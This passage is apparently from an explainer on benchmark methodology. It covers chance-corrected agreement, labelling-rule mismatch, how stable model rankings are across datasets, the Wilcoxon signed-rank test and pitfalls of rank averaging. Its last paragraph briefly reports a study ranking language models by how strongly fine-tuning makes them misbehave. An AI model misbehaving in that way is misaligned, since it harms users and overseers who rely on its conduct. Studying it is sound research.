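κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the sorting example, the labels agree for 80% of pairs and would agree for 50% by chance, so κ = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Correcting for chance matters most when classes are imbalanced. If each rule labelled 96% of pairs as clones, the labels would agree about 92% of the time (0.96² + 0.04²) even if they were unrelated.

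The baseline for judging agreement between two labelling rules is how often reviewers agree when they use the same rule. If two reviewers agree on 97% of pairs under either rule, 80% agreement between the rules shows a real difference. If they agree on only 82%, most of the disagreement between the rules may be noise. With 200 pairs, the 95% interval for an agreement of 80% is about 74% to 86%, so a few days of work can reveal a large mismatch but not a small one.

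For code, running the programs can replace some of the reading, though it introduces a rule of its own. Fang and colleagues tested the pairs in FEMPD, which three reviewers had labelled, with two methods of generating inputs. They kept only pairs whose labels both methods confirmed, which left 994 of 1,342 equivalent pairs but only 159 of 852 non-equivalent ones. An unconfirmed label isn't necessarily wrong, because two methods may differ only on an input that the tests never tried. The filtering also raised the share of equivalent pairs from 61% to 86%, so cleaning the labels created a new mismatch in class balance. (Fang and colleagues balanced the classes again in their final benchmark.)

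Another option is to rewrite code without changing its behaviour. If the labelling rule is based on behaviour, the correct label stays the same, so a detector's answer should too. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) applied 51 kinds of rewriting to three datasets, including BigCloneBench, and found that 14 detectors did not consistently keep their high scores. This tests whether a detector follows the intended rule, but it doesn't check the original labels against that rule.

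When two datasets have no inputs in common, it is harder to define how much their labelling rules differ. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure, the average difference between the two rules at the same input, has no definite value where one dataset has no data. They instead use optimal transport to match each input in one dataset with nearby inputs in the other, minimizing the total distance plus a term that spreads the matches out. They then average the difference between the labels of matched inputs. In the sorting example, every pair can be matched with itself, so the result is 20/100 = 0.2.

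The method needs labels from both datasets, and its results depend on how close the matches are. A Java method from an open-source project may have no close counterpart among contest solutions. Its nearest match could then have a different label because the code does something else, even if both datasets follow the same labelling rule.

Relabelling also helps to explain why a reference model scores lower on one dataset than on another. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on dataset A and 75% accurate on dataset B. Researchers can relabel a random sample from B under A's rule and rescore the model's existing answers. If its accuracy on the sample rises to about 95%, the labelling rule accounts for nearly all of the drop. If it stays at 75%, the cause is more likely to be B's content or class balance.

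## When model rankings survive a change of datasets

Models may still rank in the same order on two datasets that fail a comparability check. This was largely true of ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but not of the synthetic and Reddit texts in CondRelBench. A stable order is enough for many purposes, because people mostly use benchmarks to choose between models.

### Rankings that depend on the choice of tasks

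In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested how rankings change when a benchmark includes only some of its tasks. They used the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE, which has eight language-understanding tasks. Across the 70 ways to choose four of the eight, six different models had the highest average score, and there were almost 60 different top threes.

Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, gave a similar result. The model with the highest overall score was not the best at any of the five individual tasks, and leaving out a single task could put another model first.

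To compare whole rankings, they used Kendall's τ,

τ = 1 − 2 × (pairs of models ordered differently) / (all pairs of models),

which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if half of the pairs are in a different order, and −1 for opposite rankings. They ranked 32 image models on the 19 tasks of VTAB, a computer vision benchmark. The average τ between one task's ranking and the overall ranking was about 0.60, so about one pair in five was in a different order. For some tasks τ was negative.

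### Seven anomaly detectors on 690 datasets

Klüttermann, Rutinowski and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, measured how much each choice in designing a benchmark affects the ranking. They tested seven algorithms that look for unusual examples, such as fraudulent payments, on a collection of 690 datasets. A typical simulated benchmark used 100 of these, chosen at random. Their measure is

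rank instability = average over algorithms of the standard deviation of an algorithm's rank across benchmark settings.

In a comparison that varied one choice at a time and kept the others fixed, the datasets and the hyperparameters (settings picked before training) had the largest effects. The choice between AUROC and AUPRC mattered less, and random seeds hardly mattered.

The instability was about 0.34 ranks, which is large because the algorithms performed similarly. Their average ranks ranged from 3.37 to 4.88, so neighbouring algorithms were only 0.25 ranks apart on average. Five of the seven algorithms came first in more than 10% of settings, and trying at most eight random settings was enough to find one where a given competitive algorithm won. Of the two weakest algorithms, one won in only one of the 1,016 settings and the other never won.

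Using more datasets makes rankings more stable, but only up to a point. If an algorithm's rank on a single dataset is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 7, the rank has a standard deviation of 2, and the average rank over n independent datasets has a standard error of 2/√n. This is 0.4 for 25 datasets, 0.2 for 100 and 0.1 for 400. More datasets don't reduce the uncertainty from hyperparameters, which is why the total instability levelled off. Klüttermann and colleagues recommend at least 200 datasets, which reduced the total instability to about 0.2, still close to the average gap between neighbouring algorithms.

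### How the mix of easy and hard items reverses an order

A ranking can change between datasets even if every model's accuracy on each kind of item stays the same, for example when model A is better on easy items and model B is better on hard ones.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Score with 80% easy items | Score with 20% easy items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 30% | 82% | 43% |
| Model B | 90% | 45% | 81% | 54% |

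Suppose A leads B by 5 points on easy items and trails by 15 on the rest. If a share e of the items is easy, A's overall lead is 5e − 15(1 − e) = 20e − 15 points, so A leads only if more than 75% of the items are easy. A change in class balance reversed the accuracy ranking of two deepfake detectors in the same way. A change in the mix can reverse a ranking only if each model is better on some kind of item.

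Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prove a limit on this effect. They place every item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and compare a benchmark with a target, which is the mix of difficulties that the user cares about. If one model's lead over another changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then

|lead on the benchmark − lead on the target| ≤ L × W,

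where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two mixes (the least that items must move, on average, to turn one into the other). If the lead on the target is larger than L × W, the benchmark must put the two models in the same order.

In the example, let easy items have difficulty 0 and hard items 1, and let B's lead rise steadily from −5 to 15 points between them, so that L is 20. Going from 80% to 20% easy items moves 60% of the items by a distance of 1, so W is 0.6 and the limit is 12 points. B's lead changes from −1 to 11 points, which equals the limit. Because B's 11-point lead is smaller than the 12-point limit, the theorem doesn't rule out a reversal.

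The theorem assumes that a model's expected score depends on an item only through its difficulty. If two benchmarks have the same mix of difficulties but one tests algebra and the other anatomy, the limit doesn't apply. L also differs for each pair of models. Finding it requires both models' accuracy at every difficulty, and those figures are enough to calculate the lead on the target directly.

Sun and colleagues measured W for 25 language-model benchmarks, using an even spread of difficulties as the target. W was at least 0.10 for ten of them and ranged from 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard to 0.178 for ScienceQA. If L is 20 points, the mix of difficulties can change a lead by at most 0.7 points on CORE-Bench Hard and 3.6 points on ScienceQA.

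To estimate difficulties, they used a logistic formula like the one Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, in which a model of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b). Under such a formula, the more able model is more likely to be right on every item, so no mix of difficulties could reverse the order of two models. A reversal like the one between A and B can happen only where real models depart from the formula, for example because one is unusually good at hard items. The measured distances therefore show how uneven the benchmarks are, but not how often that unevenness changes a ranking.

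### Nine vision architectures on a dataset unlike ImageNet

There is also strong evidence that rankings can hold. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. They chose 1,000 nouns that are not ImageNet classes. For each noun, they took the 1,000 images from a huge web collection whose captions were most similar to the noun's dictionary definition. No person checked the labels. A classifier distinguished ImageNot images from ImageNet images with 97.0% accuracy.

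They then trained nine well-known network architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot. The order of accuracy was the same as on ImageNet. If the two orders were unrelated, this would happen by chance once in 362,880 times. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, so the best network was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both.

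A researcher who knows the expected ranking might keep tuning a network until its rank matches. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt set the same tuning budget for every architecture in advance and widened the search only if a network failed to train.

Label noise provides one example of how scores can fall without changing the order. If a share r of test labels is replaced at random by one of k classes, a model with accuracy a has an expected accuracy of

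(1 − r) × a + r/k.

This rises with a, so the models stay in the same order. With r = 30% and k = 1,000, accuracies of 57% and 85% become 40% and 60%, as on ImageNot. The match may be a coincidence, because ImageNot differs from ImageNet in much more than its labels. The argument fails if the wrong labels tend to agree with one model's mistakes. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes later theoretical work proving that noisy labels need not prevent reliable benchmarking.

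Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network, so their result concerns architectures and not finished models. Recht and colleagues tested finished models on new images. On one version of their new test set, none of the 13 models with the highest original top-5 accuracy moved by more than one place. (Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.)

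Vision models have ranked differently on different datasets. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 architectures on ImageNet and several other datasets. Error rates on insect photos correlated strongly with those on ImageNet, but on three datasets some of the best ImageNet architectures did extremely badly. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested ImageNet-trained models on six practical tasks, such as classifying satellite images and photos from wildlife cameras. On several tasks, models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not consistently better.

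Size may explain part of the difference. ImageNot has as many classes and training images as ImageNet, and Salaudeen and Hardt note that an earlier study found less stable rankings on small, older datasets.

A model ranking that holds on one new dataset may still change on another. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) ranked image networks on Kvasir, a dataset of pictures from swallowed capsule cameras, and then on two outside datasets, Galar and CV2024. The Kvasir ranking was close to the Galar ranking but only weakly related to the CV2024 ranking. Even between Kvasir and Galar, one network rose from eighth place to second.

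### Giving language models the same preparation

Language models are trained on different data, and some are trained on many more examples of a benchmark's task than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, examined whether this explains why benchmarks rank models differently. They tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after fine-tuning each model on the benchmark's own training examples. For each benchmark, they fine-tuned every model on the same examples for five passes and chose each model's learning rate from the same three options.

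| | As released | After the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models ordered differently | 24% | 12% |
| Average τ between NQ-Open and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Average τ between two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The fine-tuning equalises only the last stage of training, but it halved the number of disagreements, so unequal preparation was probably a major cause.

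Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning itself creates the common order by ranking models before fine-tuning by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. For models without instruction training, this ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, so most of the common order existed before fine-tuning.

The results depend somewhat on which models and benchmarks were included. The largest model has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and rankings of more similar models would probably agree less across benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning gave odd results, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Including them might have lowered the average agreement.

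Which of the two rankings is useful depends on whether someone plans to fine-tune the model or use it as released. Many benchmarks also have no training data, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

### How many datasets reproduce a full ranking

If models rank similarly on most datasets, a few datasets should be enough to rank them. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tested this in three fields. They described each dataset by a feature vector, covering properties such as its size or typical patterns in its data, and used only these vectors to choose a subset. One method, farthest-first selection, starts with the dataset farthest from the average vector, then repeatedly adds the dataset that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.

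For time series classification, the best method for selecting datasets reached a Spearman rank correlation of 0.95 with the full ranking using only five of 112 datasets. The next table shows the correlation averaged over subset sizes from 2 to 20 datasets, calculated from the areas under the curve that Gusev and Zaytsev report.

| Field | Datasets | Models | Random subsets | Farthest-first subsets |
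|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Text embeddings | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Random subsets of the time series and text datasets already reproduce the full ranking well, so the selected subsets succeed mostly because models rank similarly across the datasets, and only a little because of the selection method. For recommender systems, selection did no better than chance by this measure. Gusev and Zaytsev conclude that the features of those datasets provide little information about which models will do well on them.

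The recommender figures are probably too high, because each subset's ranking is compared with the ranking on the full benchmark, which includes the same datasets. This overlap matters more for a subset of 15 recommender datasets, which is half of the benchmark, than for five datasets out of 112. Reaching an average correlation of 0.90 typically took 15 recommender datasets, compared with five or six datasets in the other two fields. For the lower end of the 95% interval to exceed 0.90, the typical method needed 11 time series datasets or 12 text datasets. No method achieved this for recommender systems with 20 or fewer datasets.

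A high correlation across the whole ranking can hide errors at the top. Gusev and Zaytsev also report the mean reciprocal rank, which normally measures how close to first place a ranking puts the best model. On the text datasets, it averaged 0.44 for farthest-first subsets and 0.64 for random ones, although the farthest-first subsets had the higher rank correlation. Someone who only wants to find the best model could therefore do worse with a farthest-first subset.

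The full ranking is based on a limited sample of datasets. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain text, estimates how well its ranking would hold on other tables of the same kind. It splits the datasets into two non-overlapping groups, ranks the models on each, and calculates τ between the rankings. Both rankings contain random error, so they disagree with each other on about 1.4 times as many model pairs as either would with the ranking over all possible datasets of that kind. If the two groups order 14% of model pairs differently, each group's ranking probably has about 10% of pairs in the wrong order. This assumes that the datasets are a random sample of the ones that matter.

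### Why some rankings hold and others change

The distance between the models probably accounts for much of the conflict between these studies. Suppose that B's lead over A varies from dataset to dataset like a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The probability that an average over n random datasets puts B ahead is then

Φ(m√n / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 5 points, a model with a true lead of 10 points comes out ahead on a single dataset 98% of the time. With a true lead of 1 point, it does so 58% of the time, and it takes 100 datasets to reach 98%.

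The architectures in the ImageNot study include successive milestones from a decade of research, and their ImageNet accuracies span 28 points. The anomaly detectors were much more alike, and the SuperGLUE models were all top performers, many of them variants of one design. Unsurprisingly, the order of such similar models changes easily.

Model rankings also hold up better when every model has trained on the dataset it is tested on. Every architecture in the ImageNot study had done so, and the language models' rankings agreed more once those models had too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 500 architectures also trained on each dataset and their rankings still changed on some of them.

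The studies also use different standards for agreement between rankings. *The Benchmark Lottery* counts two top threes as different if any two models swap places, while Zhang and colleagues describe an average τ of 0.76 as remarkable consistency, although it means that 12% of pairs change order, or about 220 of the 1,830 pairs among 61 models. A general claim that rankings transfer therefore can't settle which of two models with similar scores is better.

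### Comparing two models over several datasets

To compare two models over several datasets, one should run both on every dataset and subtract one model's score from the other's on each. These paired differences remove the effect of some datasets being easier than others. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Dataset | Model A | Model B | B − A | Rank by size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
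| 1 | 91.0% | 93.1% | +2.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 63.8% | +1.4 | 3 |
| 3 | 78.5% | 79.4% | +0.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 55.0% | 58.0% | +3.0 | 7 |
| 5 | 84.2% | 86.0% | +1.8 | 4 |
| 6 | 96.1% | 96.7% | +0.6 | 1 |
| 7 | 70.3% | 72.8% | +2.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 88.0% | 73.7% | −14.3 | 8 |
| Mean | 78.2% | 77.9% | −0.25 | |

A has the higher mean, but B wins on seven of the eight datasets. The mean assumes that a point of accuracy is worth the same on every dataset, which Dehghani and colleagues doubt, because errors on different datasets may not be comparable. They pass on a recommendation by Janez Demšar to use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows:

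1. Calculate the difference between the two models on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences, and separately those of the negative ones.
4. Calculate how often the smaller sum would be this small if every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

Here the sums are 28 and 8. Of the 256 possible combinations of signs, 25 give a negative sum of 8 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 25/256 = 0.20. The result favours B but doesn't show that B is better. The test limits the influence of dataset 8, whose difference gets the highest rank no matter how large it is.

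The test needs at least six datasets to give a p-value below 0.05, because even winning on all five of five datasets gives a p-value of 2/32, or about 0.06. The datasets should also be independent. Two of the VTAB tasks are not, because they use the same pictures of simple shapes, one for counting objects and the other for judging distance.

Repeatedly sampling the same datasets doesn't add independent evidence. Gusev and Zaytsev used the Wilcoxon test on 200 such samples to compare their selection methods. For recommender systems, they report a p-value below 10⁻¹⁹ for one method's advantage over random selection. The advantage averaged about 0.05 places in the ranking, and all 200 samples came from the same 30 datasets.

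The Wilcoxon test checks whether one model tends to be better than another across datasets. Rotem Dror and colleagues, cited by Dehghani and colleagues, propose checking whether it is better on every dataset by testing each one separately and correcting for the number of tests. Comparing many models also requires a correction, since even seven models make 21 pairs.

### What averages hide

Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of unequal scales, but adding a model can then change the order of the models already there, as Zhang and Hardt (2024) show in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. In their example, four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3, three tasks give 2, 3, 1, and two give 3, 1, 2. Without model 3, model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks. With model 3 included, models 1 and 2 tie with ten pairwise wins each,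 and model 3 has seven.

They then add a fourth model. It ranks below model 2 on all nine tasks but below model 1 on only six, so model 2 has 19 wins and model 1 has 16. (The paper reports 17, which doesn't match its rankings.) Model 2 is now ahead, even though the order of the first three models didn't change on any task.

Average scores have a similar weakness. Replacing half of a task's labels at random keeps the expected order of the models on that task but halves the gaps between them. The task then counts half as much in the average, which can change the overall order. Zhang and Hardt found, across 18 benchmarks, that the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more such irrelevant changes could alter its overall ranking.

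The best protection is to publish the score of every model on every dataset. In the invented example, readers would then see that A's higher mean comes entirely from dataset 8. That dataset may contain a labelling error, or it may be the only one that resembles a user's own data, which would make A the better choice for that user. Where possible, researchers should also report scores separately for easy and hard items, so that readers can recalculate the result for a different mix of the two.

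Rank correlations can show how stable a model ranking is across datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks language models by how strongly fine-tuning on each of 13 datasets makes them misbehave. The rank correlation between pairs of datasets averaged 0.80, with a low of 0.33. Leaving out any one dataset produced an overall ranking that still had a correlation of at least 0.905 with the original. That is a mild test because the other 12 datasets stay the same, so the correlations between pairs are a better guide to what might happen on a new dataset.
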